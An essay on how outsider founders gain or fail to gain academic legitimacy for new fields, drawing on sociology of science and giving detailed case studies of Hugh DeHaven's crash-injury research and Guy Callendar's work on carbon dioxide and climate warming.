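# Outsider founders and the academic legitimacy of new safety research fields

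## Outsider founders, academic legitimacy and how to compare them

An outsider founder starts a line of research without the degree, post or disciplinary membership expected by the people who would normally judge it. Crash-injury research began this way, and an outsider revived the idea that carbon dioxide warms the climate. Cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them), molecular nanotechnology (a proposal to build things atom by atom with very small machines) and AI safety (research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence) also had outsider founders. Two warnings about the ozone layer in the early 1970s are milder cases, since they came from established scientists working in areas that other people regarded as their own. Some of these fields now have journals, professorships and public money, but cryonics has very little of any of these after some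 sixty years.

A founder's standing matters because experts cannot check every claim. Checking an unfamiliar argument properly can take weeks, so most scientists use the claimant's degree, post and record to judge whether it deserves the time. This is often sensible, because training is some evidence that a claim is worth checking, but it also means that experts will sometimes dismiss a true warning along with the false ones.

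The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi held that science needs an authoritative body of opinion and has to run the risk of its mistakes, even though scientists had long rejected his own theory of adsorption (how gases stick to surfaces). According to an account of his views that Mars Hill Audio reproduces, quantum theory took eleven years after 1900 to win final acceptance, and Polanyi's theory took longer than that to be vindicated.

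But neither Polanyi nor Max Planck, who started quantum theory, was an outsider. *Challenging dominant physics paradigms*, a study that contacted dozens of well-qualified scientists who dispute established physics, argues that most scientists have little career incentive to examine unconventional ideas, whoever proposes them. So a hostile reception alone is not evidence of a penalty for being an outsider. The penalty, if there is one, is the resistance beyond what a professor with the same idea would have met.

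### Kinds of outsider

Some outsiders have no degree, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and turned it towards the dangers of advanced AI. Others trained in a different discipline. Guy Callendar, who argued in 1938 that burning fossil fuels was already warming the climate, was a steam engineer. Others have advanced qualifications but work outside universities and government laboratories. Eric Drexler, the main advocate of molecular nanotechnology, earned a doctorate at MIT in 1991 and then held no academic post for many years. These categories overlap, since chemists could also object that Drexler was not a chemist, and some founders are further outside their field than others.

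Different kinds of outsider also face different handicaps. A referee notices a missing degree at once. An engineer writing about climate can draw on a professional reputation, but meteorologists may doubt that the engineer knows the basics of meteorology. A qualified researcher without an academic post might get a fair reading and still have no doctoral students, no laboratory and, under many funders' rules, no right to apply for a grant. Recruitment and funding then suffer even if everybody finds the researcher's argument convincing.

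Outsiders also use reputation as a shortcut for judging one another. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper hostile to the AI safety movement, describes it as an insular community that grew up mainly outside the academy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which is friendlier, draws on a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues and notes the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation. People who reject the universities' ranking of experts still need one, and they tend to build their own.

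### Legitimacy, and who grants it

Academic legitimacy is the acceptance of a field's questions as proper research. Its signs include journals, academic posts, students, grants and citations from people outside the founding circle. The idea comes from the study of organisations. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) defines legitimacy as a general perception that what an entity does is desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of some social group, and most later researchers use this definition.

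Suchman separated three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy on whether the thing makes sense to people and, eventually, whether they take it for granted. A research field would have pragmatic legitimacy if a head of department expected it to bring in students and grants, and moral legitimacy if colleagues thought its members argued honestly and published through the proper channels. It would have cognitive legitimacy once people no longer asked why anyone would study it.

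Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, review 1,299 publications and conference papers. They drop "desirable" from the definition of legitimacy because it invites confusion with reputation (being liked or favoured) and status (honour and group membership). A founder can therefore be famous and admired while chemists still don't see the field as chemistry. They also replace a simple yes or no with four states: accepted (nobody questions it), proper (it was recently examined and passed), debated and illegitimate. They think the middle of this range is unstable because people tend to push most cases towards one end or the other. Their account is about organisations, and they say only that much of it may apply to other things, so using it for research fields is an extension.

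Their review describes a model by Leigh Tost, one of the co-authors, in which people mostly judge legitimacy passively, from whatever cues are available, and evaluate it actively only when someone contests it or a shock makes them reconsider. If scientists behave like this, a founder's reputation mostly influences people who never read the paper. It would also explain why it helps to have a credentialed ally, a person with recognised standing who restates, tests or vouches for the outsider's claim, since the ally gives those same people a different cue.

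The review also lists several sources of legitimacy, including the state, the professions, the media and public opinion. Each judges by its own routine, and they can disagree. A bestselling book brings public attention but may irritate the specialists whose acceptance the author needs. A government can fund a programme that few academics respect, and manufacturers can use a result for years before any department teaches it. Public attention, government funding and industrial use are not academic legitimacy, though any of them may help or hurt a field's chances of getting it.

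### Boundary work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for what scientists do when they refuse someone legitimacy. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) defines it as attributing chosen characteristics to science in order to mark some other activity as non-science. Scientists do this to extend their authority into other professions' territory, to protect their autonomy by placing blame for bad consequences elsewhere, and to keep a monopoly by excluding rivals with labels such as "pseudo", "deviant" or "amateur". They choose different characteristics for different opponents. John Tyndall, a Victorian lecturer and campaigner for science, presented science as empirical when arguing against the clergy and as theoretical when arguing against engineers.

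Gieryn's example of monopoly is phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Franz Joseph Gall, an anatomist and physician, taught that the brain consists of separate organs, each serving one mental faculty, and that a larger organ means a stronger faculty. His followers inferred people's character from bumps on the skull. The most vocal follower in Edinburgh was George Combe, a lawyer.

Some of the opposition to phrenology was ordinary scientific criticism. Combe held that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments and found the opposite, and Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Other opposition was about people, as when Hamilton challenged Combe to name a single practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology. Combe answered that the experts had already shown their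 contempt and could not judge fairly. He told audiences to observe nature for themselves and compared himself to Galileo, Harvey and Newton.

Combe failed to win academic legitimacy for phrenology. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of Logic, the School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely admitted the subject for debate, and he never got a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Yet he successfully lobbied for rehabilitation programmes in prisons on phrenological grounds, so his lack of academic standing did not end his influence on public policy. Physiological psychologists adopted some of Gall's ideas but did not accept Combe into their field.

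Combe's theory did badly when Hamilton tested it, but the anatomists also had a professional territory to defend, so it is hard to say which defeated him. Gieryn did not need to separate the two explanations, because his paper is about how scientists draw the line between science and non-science, and he explicitly declines to accuse the anatomists of bad faith. But separating them is the main task for anyone who wants to know how a founder's reputation affects a field.

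### Movements and high-status leaders

Boundary work describes the defenders. The best-known theory of the challengers is that of Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements*, who borrowed from research on protest movements. A scientific or intellectual movement, in their sense, is a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. They offer four propositions:

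- A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about the main tendencies of their field.
- It is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to key resources, such as jobs, research money and prestige.
- It is more likely to succeed the more places it has (laboratories, conferences, graduate departments) where members can spend time with possible recruits.
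- Its success depends on members framing their ideas in ways that fit the concerns of people already in the field.

Status appears in the proposition about emergence because dissent is risky, and a senior scholar with a secure post can take that risk. This does not mean that movements with eminent leaders always win. But the propositions about success also favour such leaders, though less directly, because eminent professors bring prestige, influence appointments, and already work in the departments where graduate students are.

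An outsider founder starts with almost none of this. If Frickel and Gross are right, movements with outsider founders should be rare, and those that last should either gain high-status champions or find their own money and meeting places.

Frickel went further in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). He called it a largely mistaken belief that the best new ideas drive science. In his view, good ideas are necessary but not enough, and the ideas that win are the ones whose champions build networks and alliances. That may well be right about how fields grow. But the theory deliberately explains the acceptance of an idea as a social outcome, without considering whether the idea is true, so it can't be used to distinguish a sound programme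 that lacked friends from an unsound one that deserved to fail.

*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a commentary on the theory, argues instead that "general theory" is too grand a name, because the theory lists conditions that help or hinder movements but gives little detail on how particular institutions and networks produced particular results. Frickel concedes something close to this in the interview, saying that single case studies do not generalise and asking for explicitly comparative work.

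### What to compare

A founder's reputation could affect who joins a field, who pays for it, and what other experts do with its arguments.

Recruitment means the arrival of people able to do the research. The most important recruits for academic legitimacy come from the adjacent discipline, the established field whose members would naturally judge the new one. For cryonics, that field is cryobiology, the study of living things at low temperatures. These recruits bring methods and can train students. A full lecture hall is evidence of little besides public attention. The best evidence that the founder's reputation affected recruitment would be a researcher's statement, ideally from the time, that they stayed away because of the founder. A professional society's rule against members who take up the subject is nearly as good.

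The source of a founder's funding matters as much as the amount. A peer-reviewed grant shows that specialists thought the proposal worth funding, while a gift from a rich admirer shows only that one person did. Rejection letters that give reasons would be the most useful documents. A low total proves little, because the founder may never have applied for grants. The order of events also matters, because funding can be both a cause and a result of respect: money pays for posts, posts bring respect, and respect brings more money.

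Uptake means that experts engage with an argument, adopt it or build on it, not just that they have heard of it. A survey in which most chemists recognise a founder's name measures fame. A careful published refutation is a kind of uptake, because someone spent time on the argument. Citation counts can overstate uptake, because authors often cite a founder in an opening sentence and use nothing from the work. The fate of Gall's ideas is a reason to assess the claim and the people who campaigned for it separately.

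The cleanest test would be to show the same judges the same claim attributed to different people, and some experimenters have done this with manuscripts. Historical cases are only rough versions of this test. In most of them, a credentialed ally repeats what an outsider said earlier, but the ally has usually added data or better calculations, which may be what persuaded people.

### False claims and selected cases

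A field founded by outsiders may also fail because its claims are false. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a study for the funder then called the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2017) examined why cryonics and molecular nanotechnology grew so slowly. Muehlhauser suspected that hostility between their advocates and neighbouring scientists contributed, but was very uncertain and allowed that doubts about whether either technology is feasible might fully explain the slow growth. The hostility itself may have come from the advocates' conduct rather than their status as outsiders. Muehlhauser reports that early advocates in both fields courted the public before doing much technical work and were dismissive of neighbouring scientists, which would have made enemies even for a tenured professor.

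The timing of a rejection gives slight evidence of whether reputation caused it. If experts rejected a claim before anyone could test it and accepted it once a test supported it, the claimant's reputation may explain the rejection, but so may resistance to novelty. If they rejected it after it failed a test, the failure explains most of the rejection. Some claims, such as those about reviving frozen patients, can't be decisively tested for decades. Experts then have little to judge by except general plausibility and the claimant's standing, so reputation probably matters most where mistakes take longest to correct.

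Combe could invoke Galileo because Galileo turned out to be right, but nobody invokes the outsiders who were ignored and wrong. A list of vindicated outsiders will therefore make experts look foolish however good their judgment is on average. *Movement Emergence and Success*, which addresses the same problem in the study of protest, recommends comparing all attempts at mobilisation, or better, all the communities "at risk" of it, instead of only the rare movements that succeeded. Researchers could do this because federal environmental requirements helped them identify communities facing risky projects, and they could then check how many had organised against the projects.

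No such register exists for outsider founders. Frickel and Gross deliberately included failed movements, which is an improvement, but even those had to be fairly successful for sociologists to have heard of them. Muehlhauser chose cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk and partly because good sources existed. Seven well-documented efforts have the same limitation. They can show how a founder's reputation affected particular people at particular moments, but not what share of true warnings experts dismiss, because most people whose warnings got no reply left no record.

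## Hugh DeHaven and the study of crash injuries

Hugh DeHaven (1895–1980) was an American inventor who argued that the design of a vehicle's interior largely determines who survives a crash. He had no research post until 1942, when Cornell University's medical college in New York gave him a project to run. By 1968 the US government required car makers to follow his principle. Few outsider founders have done as well, which raises the question of what held him back before 1942 and what changed.

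### From a flying accident to a theory of injury

After the US Army turned him down as a pilot in 1916, DeHaven joined the Royal Flying Corps in Canada. On a training flight the next year, another pilot used DeHaven's aeroplane as a target for gunnery practice and collided with it. Both aeroplanes fell 500 feet and the other pilot died. DeHaven had two broken legs and a ruptured liver, gall bladder and pancreas. When he examined the wreckage, he blamed the worst of these injuries on the large pointed buckle of his safety belt. He spent the rest of his service as a clerk who collected bodies, and noticed similar patterns in other airmen's injuries.

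DeHaven thought that particular objects in the cockpit caused particular injuries in air crashes, and that engineers could change those objects. The usual view at the time, according to *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)* (Ramsey, 2015), was that anyone who survived a crash had been lucky.

Accounts of DeHaven's education differ. Flight Safety Foundation's *Hugh DeHaven* says he earned a mechanical engineering degree from Cornell in 1915. According to Ramsey, he completed three years of a four-year course at Cornell and Columbia, then decided after the war that he was too old to go back. Ramsey's version is more likely, because DeHaven only left secondary school in 1914 and was studying at Columbia the year after the supposed degree. Either way, he was much more of an outsider to medicine than to engineering.

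DeHaven worked as an inventor from 1920 to 1933. In 1935 he saw a car accident that badly injured the driver's face, and he began investigating injuries on his own. He dropped eggs onto foam from ten feet and studied patients at Bellevue Hospital in New York who had hurt their heads in falls. In his obituary column *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety*, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader quotes DeHaven's conclusion from such cases that a head can be injured when it hits something solid at about 15 miles per hour, but that a surface that yields even slightly gives a great deal of protection.

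### The 1942 paper on falls

DeHaven could not deliberately put people in crashes, so he studied people who had survived similar impacts in long falls. He chose eight falls from newspaper cuttings and calculated the forces in each. The height of the fall gave the landing speed, and the depth of the dent in the ground or roof gave the stopping distance. He then compared the forces with the injuries. The journal *War Medicine* published the study in 1942, with a title that gave the range of heights as 50 to 150 feet.

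*Newsweek* summarised several of his cases that August, and Weird Universe's *Longest fall without a parachute* reproduces the summary. In one of them, a 42-year-old woman jumped from a sixth floor, fell 55 feet and landed on her left side and back in well-packed garden soil. She hit the ground at 37 miles per hour and left a hollow 4 inches deep. If she slowed at a constant rate, her deceleration was

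v² / 2d

where v is the landing speed and d is the stopping distance. In feet and seconds, v is 54.3 and d is one third, so the deceleration was about 4,420 feet per second per second. Dividing by 32.2, the acceleration due to gravity, gives about 137 times gravity, or 137 g. It lasted roughly an eightieth of a second. She got up and remarked that she wasn't even hurt. If she had landed on something that gave way by only half an inch, the figure would have been eight times higher, at around 1,100 g.

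The formula also explains why people die from slipping on a pavement. A head that hits concrete at 15 miles per hour and stops within 0.3 inches undergoes about 300 g, while one that hits a panel at 50 miles per hour and dents it by six inches undergoes about 167 g. DeHaven made this comparison with ice in place of concrete, and it was most of his argument for redesigning dashboards.

Other people in the study were more badly injured but still survived. A 27-year-old woman fell head first from a seventh storey through a wooden roof, breaking three of its beams. She fractured a vertebra in her neck but could sit up in bed the same day. Another woman fell seventeen floors and landed sitting on a metal ventilator box, which she crushed by 18 inches. She broke both arms and a leg, then sat up and demanded to go back to her room.

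DeHaven concluded from these cases that the body can withstand about 200 g for a very short time if the force acts across the body rather than along its length. Aircraft and cars that spread the force and slowed the body over a longer distance should therefore save many people in crashes that seemed unsurvivable.

The figure of 200 g, which *Newsweek* attached to the ventilator fall, is less certain than the argument. Ignoring air resistance, the average deceleration in multiples of gravity is the height of the fall divided by the stopping distance. A fall of 150 feet, the greatest height in the paper's title, with a stopping distance of 18 inches gives 100 g. For 200 g to be correct, either she stopped in a shorter distance than the dent suggests, or the figure is a momentary peak rather than an average. A peak of twice the average is quite plausible, but nobody can determine it from the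 crushed ventilator.

All eight people had also survived, and DeHaven did not report how many others died in similar falls. This would invalidate an estimate of average tolerance, but it matters much less for his main point, since a few well-documented survivals are enough to refute the belief that such impacts always kill.

Later researchers accepted DeHaven's approach but qualified his number. Snyder (1963), in *Human survivability of extreme impacts in free fall*, a report for the federal aviation authorities, applied the approach to 137 survivors who had landed at up to 79 miles per hour. McKenney (1970), in *Human Tolerance to Abrupt Accelerations*, warned that nobody can repeat an accident to check it, and that working out the exact forces afterwards is very difficult. By then most researchers agreed that tolerance depends on the size of the deceleration, how long it lasts, how quickly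 it builds up, its direction, and how well straps hold the body. A NASA survey, *Human Tolerance to Rapidly Applied Accelerations*, found that the straps, which DeHaven's falling subjects did not have, matter most.

### A base at Cornell

DeHaven spent much of the 1930s pressing his ideas on the small aviation industry. According to Nader, aviation safety officials at the US Department of Commerce eventually became interested but did not pay for any research. As late as 1941, the chief medical examiner of New York objected that no two people are alike, so nobody could generalise about injuries from one person to another. In an excerpt from his book *Applied Minds* on Scroll.in, Guru Madhavan writes that some people called DeHaven a crackpot, but does not name them.

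None of these objections was about his lack of a degree. The medical examiner's was substantive and partly right, since people differ a good deal in what they can survive. The Commerce officials seem to have liked the idea but found no money for it, which looks more like a lack of demand than a judgment on DeHaven.

DeHaven then gained two eminent supporters, John Fulton, who studied acceleration at Yale, and Eugene DuBois, a professor of medicine and physiology at Cornell. Flight Safety Foundation's *Eugene DuBois* calls DuBois a key proponent of the research. In 1940 he had become chairman of the National Research Council's Committee on Aviation Medicine, whose job was to make military aircraft more effective and keep more of their crews alive. He could therefore vouch for DeHaven to other doctors, and he knew which parts of the government wanted the work.

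Ramsey credits the falls paper with bringing DeHaven to the attention of Fulton and DuBois. But the Crash Injury Research project at Cornell's medical college began in March 1942, and *Newsweek* was still reporting the paper as news in late August. Nader writes that DeHaven did the study before he moved to Cornell and published it afterwards, which fits these dates better. If Nader is right, Fulton and DuBois backed an unpublished analysis by a man without institutional support.

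DeHaven directed the project until 1954, with funding from federal agencies and from civilian and military aviation organizations. Its main tool was a standard report form, which investigators used to record the same details about the wreckage and injuries at each crash. The staff then coded the answers and looked for patterns. Collecting many cases was a sensible response to the medical examiner's point that bodies vary. The project also worked on padded instrument panels, better harnesses and seats that absorb force.

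Working from a university let DeHaven recruit staff, though most were not leading doctors. Howard Hasbrook, who joined in 1950 and became director in 1955, had been a flight instructor and test pilot. Like DeHaven, he began studying crash injuries after his own serious crash, according to the Arizona Aviation Hall of Fame's *A. Howard Hasbrook*.

### From aircraft to cars

In the early 1950s DeHaven turned to road accidents. *Safety in accidents*, an article in the journal *Technology and Culture*, credits him with founding Cornell's Automotive Crash Injury Research project in 1953. Other accounts credit a colleague, John Moore, and date it to 1952. The project used the same method as for aircraft but had far more crashes to study. By 1958 twelve states and one city had supplied data, and one report on side windows drew on 715 accidents.

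The Army's Surgeon General and the National Institutes of Health paid for most of this work, and Ford and Chrysler added grants. Nader, who disliked the car makers, calls the government's contribution tiny.

DeHaven explained the idea to the public by comparing a car to a packing case. A good case stays shut when dropped, and padding stops the contents from hitting the inside. The Rumpus' *What's Good for General Motors Was…* (2009) quotes him as saying that car occupants were travelling like "fragile, valuable objects loose inside a container". His colleagues used two crash-test dummies, Thin Man and Half Pint, to show how a collision throws unbelted people into metal dashboards. In 1956, the insurer Liberty Mutual paid for a demonstration car with the Cornell features.

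### Why aviation medicine accepted him

An argument that others can test within a few years depends much less on who first made it. People could check DeHaven's claims without trusting him, by measuring dents, looking up medical records and running their own experiments. Small groups at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico and at the University of California, Los Angeles, did so and confirmed his basic findings. The best known of these researchers was John Paul Stapp, an Air Force doctor who rode a rocket sled in 1954 to study sudden stops.

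The war created demand for crash injury research. In his paper on falls, DeHaven noted that military aircraft were landing faster and that more pilots were dying as a result. There is some evidence that this demand would have produced the research without him. McKenney describes German scientists in the early 1940s who began measuring how much impact the spine can take because trainee glider pilots were suffering spinal injuries.

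DuBois and Fulton gave DeHaven the high-status support that Frickel and Gross's theory of intellectual movements would predict he needed. An unemployed inventor probably could not have obtained hospital and crash records from across the country in his own name, however good his calculations were.

DeHaven was also working on a subject that no established field claimed. Doctors and public health officials in the 1930s mostly treated accidents as bad luck or carelessness. If they responded at all, they counted the deaths and told people to be more careful. The medical examiner was sceptical, but no department had spent decades teaching that the body could not survive 100 g. Established fields began to claim the subject once it became important. By 1970, McKenney reports, engineers and physicians each considered impact research part of their own field.

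DeHaven gained all these advantages between about 1940 and 1942, so we can't tell from his career how much each one contributed. The war was probably the most important, because he had been making much the same argument for years, and officials who already found it interesting had not funded his work. But the falls study was also new, and he might have had a better hearing in 1935 if he had already done it.

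### The car makers and federal regulation

The car industry was harder to convince than the Air Force. The Rumpus describes tremendous resistance from Detroit to safety reforms in the 1950s and 1960s. Ford and Chrysler did provide grants, and the manufacturers gradually adopted some of Cornell's features, so Nader goes too far when he accuses them of doing nothing while they spent heavily on styling. But the companies had a commercial reason to resist, unrelated to DeHaven's qualifications.

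William Haddon, a physician who became the first head of the federal highway safety agency, described two arguments against designing cars to make crashes survivable in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, a talk from about 1967. One was that crashes were too rare to design for. The other was that cars and drivers should not crash in the first place, so nobody had a duty to make crashes survivable. Haddon answered the first by estimating that at least one car in five would injure an occupant before it was scrapped. If that was roughly right, a manufacturer could expect such crashes as part of a car's normal use.

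Nader read the falls paper as a law student in the mid-1950s and says it laid the basis for the campaign that led to the federal safety laws of 1966. By January 1968 federal rules required steering assemblies that absorb energy instead of impaling the driver, laminated windscreens, and belts that hold the upper body. Other standards covered door locks, so that the "packing case" would stay shut. Haddon cited preliminary research suggesting that the new steering assemblies cut driver injuries and deaths by 70 to 80 per cent. DeHaven also patented a three-point belt, but most cars today use the version designed by Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo.

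Specialists used DeHaven's work and acknowledged it. Haddon credited him with starting the whole approach, and reprinted the falls paper in a 1964 textbook that became a standard reference for university-trained injury researchers. McKenney put him first in a list of pioneers. Nader nevertheless claimed that the scientific and engineering establishment never recognised DeHaven, partly because he had no advanced degree. Honours did come late; the Department of Transportation gave him an award the year before he died. Melvin (2010), in *Injury Biomechanics at The University of Michigan*, traces the university discipline that followed to Stapp's experiments in the 1950s and the national concern with car safety in the 1960s. DeHaven's lack of an advanced degree may have reduced the credit he received, but there is little sign that it slowed the use of his findings after 1942.

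## Guy Callendar and warming from carbon dioxide

Guy Stewart Callendar (1898–1964) was a British steam engineer who linked fossil fuels to a warming climate in 1938. He did the research in his own time and never held an academic post. He was right that carbon dioxide was building up in the air and that this warms the climate, but most meteorologists doubted both points for another twenty years.

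The theory predated Callendar. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius, a Swedish physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 °C. Four years later another Swede, Knut Ångström, published an experiment that seemed to refute him. An assistant had sent infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide, reduced the gas by a third, and found that hardly any more radiation got through. Ångström concluded that the gas already absorbed nearly all the radiation it could, so adding more would make little difference. Water vapour also seemed to block the same wavelengths. According to Fleming's *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climate Change*, George Simpson, who ran Britain's Meteorological Office, wrote in 1929 that scientists generally accepted that changes in carbon dioxide had no appreciable effect on climate.

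### An amateur with good connections

Callendar's father was a professor of physics at Imperial College London, known for an accurate platinum thermometer. Callendar earned a certificate in mechanics and mathematics in 1922 and became his father's research assistant, studying the physics of steam. Physics Today's *Guy Callendar* dates his interest in collecting weather and climate data to the years after his father's death in 1930.

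Callendar was an expert in some of the physics needed to study warming from carbon dioxide. *The Callendar Effect*, a biography by Fleming (2007), describes him as a specialist in infrared physics who wrote the standard reference book on steam at high temperatures and pressures. He was a Fellow of the Royal Meteorological Society, served on its council, and published in its journal.

Callendar was not a professional meteorologist and didn't pretend to be. According to Weart's *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming*, he gave his occupation as "steam technologist" when he presented his paper to the Society. Climatology was then a minor branch of meteorology, and climatologists mostly compiled weather statistics for farmers and engineers. Callendar probably knew more than most of them about how gases absorb heat, but less than the leading meteorologists about how air moves.

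### The 1938 paper

Callendar first estimated that burning fossil fuels had released about 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that three quarters of it was still in the air. He then looked through old measurements from many countries, kept only those he thought came from clean air, and found that the concentration had risen by 6 per cent between 1880 and 1935. *CO2, the greenhouse effect and global warming*, by Anderson, Hawkins and Jones, gives these figures. The two results roughly agree, since three quarters of 150 billion tonnes would raise the concentration by about 5 per cent.

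Callendar used monthly temperature records from 147 weather stations, mostly published by the Smithsonian Institution. He adjusted for the stations' uneven spread around the world and found that the land had warmed by about 0.3 °C since 1880. Cities are warmer than the countryside and had been growing, so he compared urban with rural stations. He found no sign that cities had caused the rise, though his samples were small.

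The third part was the radiation calculation. Callendar divided the atmosphere into layers, each with its own temperature, water vapour and carbon dioxide. He calculated how much more infrared radiation would reach the ground if the carbon dioxide increased, and how much the ground would have to warm to get rid of the extra heat. Fleming gives the result as 2 °C for a doubling. The warming depends on the ratio of the new concentration to the old one, so for smaller increases it is approximately

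2 °C × log₂(C₂ / C₁)

where C₁ and C₂ are the concentrations before and after. For a rise of 6 per cent this gives 0.17 °C, or about 0.03 °C per decade between 1880 and 1935. The stations had warmed twice as fast, so Callendar attributed about half of the warming to carbon dioxide.

Historians disagree about some details. Fleming gives the rise in carbon dioxide as 10 per cent, which would explain nearly all the warming. Anderson and colleagues credit Callendar with allowing for the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which adds to the warming. But Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *The Sky is Rising!*, say that he left this effect out and that doing so was a step backwards from Arrhenius.

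Callendar predicted further warming of only 0.16 °C by the end of the twentieth century. The actual warming over the century was about 0.6 °C. His main mistake was to assume that the world would keep burning fuel at the same rate, when emissions grew exponentially. Anderson and colleagues fitted a curve to his results, put in the century's actual greenhouse gases and air pollution, and got 0.52 °C. Callendar himself expected the warming to be beneficial, because it would help northern farmers and delay the next ice age.

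### How his temperatures compare with modern ones

Hawkins and Jones (2013), in *On increasing global temperatures*, compared Callendar's series with CRUTEM4, a modern record of land temperatures, leaving out the polar regions as he had. The modern record uses more than 200 stations for 1880 and more than 2,000 for 1935, yet the correlation between the two series' annual figures was 0.81. For a longer series that Callendar published in 1961, using many more stations, the correlation was 0.92.

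Callendar's 1938 temperature series varies less from year to year than the modern one, although averaging fewer stations would normally produce more variation. Hawkins and Jones could not explain this. The two records share many of the same old thermometer readings, so comparing them mainly tests how Callendar selected and averaged the readings, which he did well. He had remarked that a moderate number of reliable stations would be enough for very large areas, and later research suggests that as few as 50 well-spaced stations are enough for annual averages.

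Callendar was less successful in explaining the warming. Hawkins and Jones think it probably had several causes, including natural fluctuation, the sun, recovery from large volcanic eruptions and human activity. Archer and Pierrehumbert say human influence did not exceed natural variability until the 1970s. He was therefore lucky that the early twentieth century warmed as much as it did, since carbon dioxide alone would have given him a much weaker trend to detect.

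### The discussion at the Royal Meteorological Society

The Society's journal printed the discussion after the paper. Simpson objected that Callendar had considered only radiation, although rising air carries a great deal of heat upwards. Other criticism concerned the radiation physics and the accuracy of the carbon dioxide measurements. One participant asked for more detail on how carbon moves between the air, the sea and living things. Callendar answered that his notes on this were eight times as long as the rest of the paper and he had no room to publish them.

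These points were all substantive. Weart writes that most meteorologists dismissed the calculations with "a few condescending remarks", but does not quote any, so it is hard to tell whether they were about Callendar's standing or his theory. Simpson, at least, could have rejected the theory without knowing anything about Callendar, because he had already rejected it in print nine years earlier, when its best-known advocate was Arrhenius.

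### Which objections were reasonable

Simpson was right that Callendar had left out rising air. The same omission weakened greenhouse calculations for another quarter of a century, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026). Critics could also point out that warmer, damper air might form more clouds, which would reflect sunlight and limit the warming. Callendar conceded that the outcome depended on clouds and other processes that nobody could yet calculate.

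Doubts about the carbon dioxide measurements were reasonable too. Nineteenth-century scientists had found that the level rose near a flock of sheep and fell in London on a bank holiday. Ice cores have since confirmed that Callendar chose good readings, but in 1938 a sceptic could fairly suspect him of choosing the ones that suited his theory. As late as the mid-1950s, a network of 15 Scandinavian stations produced readings that differed by up to a factor of two.

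The oceans were another serious problem for Callendar's argument, because they hold about fifty times as much carbon as the air and might absorb whatever people added. He replied in 1940 that the surface water would soon take up all it could, and that the deep water would take thousands of years to reach the surface. This was a good answer, but nobody had measured how fast the oceans turn over.

Most experts found the weakest objection to Callendar's theory decisive. They believed, following Ångström, that carbon dioxide and water vapour already blocked all the radiation they could. But the Earth loses heat to space from the thin upper air, where there is little water vapour. Adding carbon dioxide there makes heat escape from a greater height, where the air is colder and radiates less, so the surface warms until the Earth again loses as much heat as it receives. Callendar understood this,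 and in 1941 he also argued that the two gases do not absorb exactly the same wavelengths. In the same year a US Weather Bureau publication called the overlap a "fatal blow" to the theory, and a standard American handbook repeated the argument in 1951.

The experts had little evidence for such confidence. Callendar had to use decades-old absorption measurements, because physicists had since been more interested in which wavelengths a gas absorbs than in how strongly it absorbs them. The experts could fairly call his case unproven, but nobody had refuted it.

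Callendar, an amateur, got more attention for his work on carbon dioxide than E. O. Hulburt, a physicist at the US Naval Research Laboratory. Hulburt calculated in 1931 that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 4 °C, but he published in a physics journal that few meteorologists read, and hardly anyone noticed. Callendar published in the meteorologists' own journal, and climatology textbooks of the 1940s and 1950s routinely mentioned him, if only briefly.

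### Plass, Revelle and Keeling

Military research removed the objection about absorption. In the 1940s better instruments showed that, at the low pressures of the upper air, each absorption band is a cluster of narrow lines with gaps between them. The lines of carbon dioxide and water vapour mostly fall at different wavelengths, as Hulburt and Callendar had claimed. In 1956 Gilbert Plass, a theoretical physicist who worked on infrared radiation, calculated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause 3 to 4 °C of warming. He confirmed Callendar's claim about absorption, but his method relied on the new measurements and a digital computer. His calculation ignored changes in clouds, and meteorologists found it too crude to be convincing.

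Roger Revelle directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, and the US Navy provided much of his funding. He had heard Callendar's and Plass's arguments, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Roger Revelle's Discovery* (2021). With the chemist Hans Suess, he used radioactive carbon to study how quickly the sea takes up carbon dioxide. They found that a typical carbon dioxide molecule in the air enters the sea within about ten years, and at first concluded that the oceans were absorbing most of the fossil carbon. This conflicted with Callendar's insistence that the level in the air was rising, and Suess was unhappy with the result.

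Revelle then realised that the chemistry of seawater pushes much of the added gas back into the air, so the surface layer could take up only about a tenth as much as a simple calculation suggested. He taped a paragraph about this onto the draft of his 1957 paper with Suess. Callendar had given them a discrepancy to explain, though he did not discover the mechanism and admitted in 1958 that he still did not understand why the oceans were absorbing so little. Fleming notes that Revelle and Suess called the rise in carbon dioxide from burning fuel the "Callendar effect".

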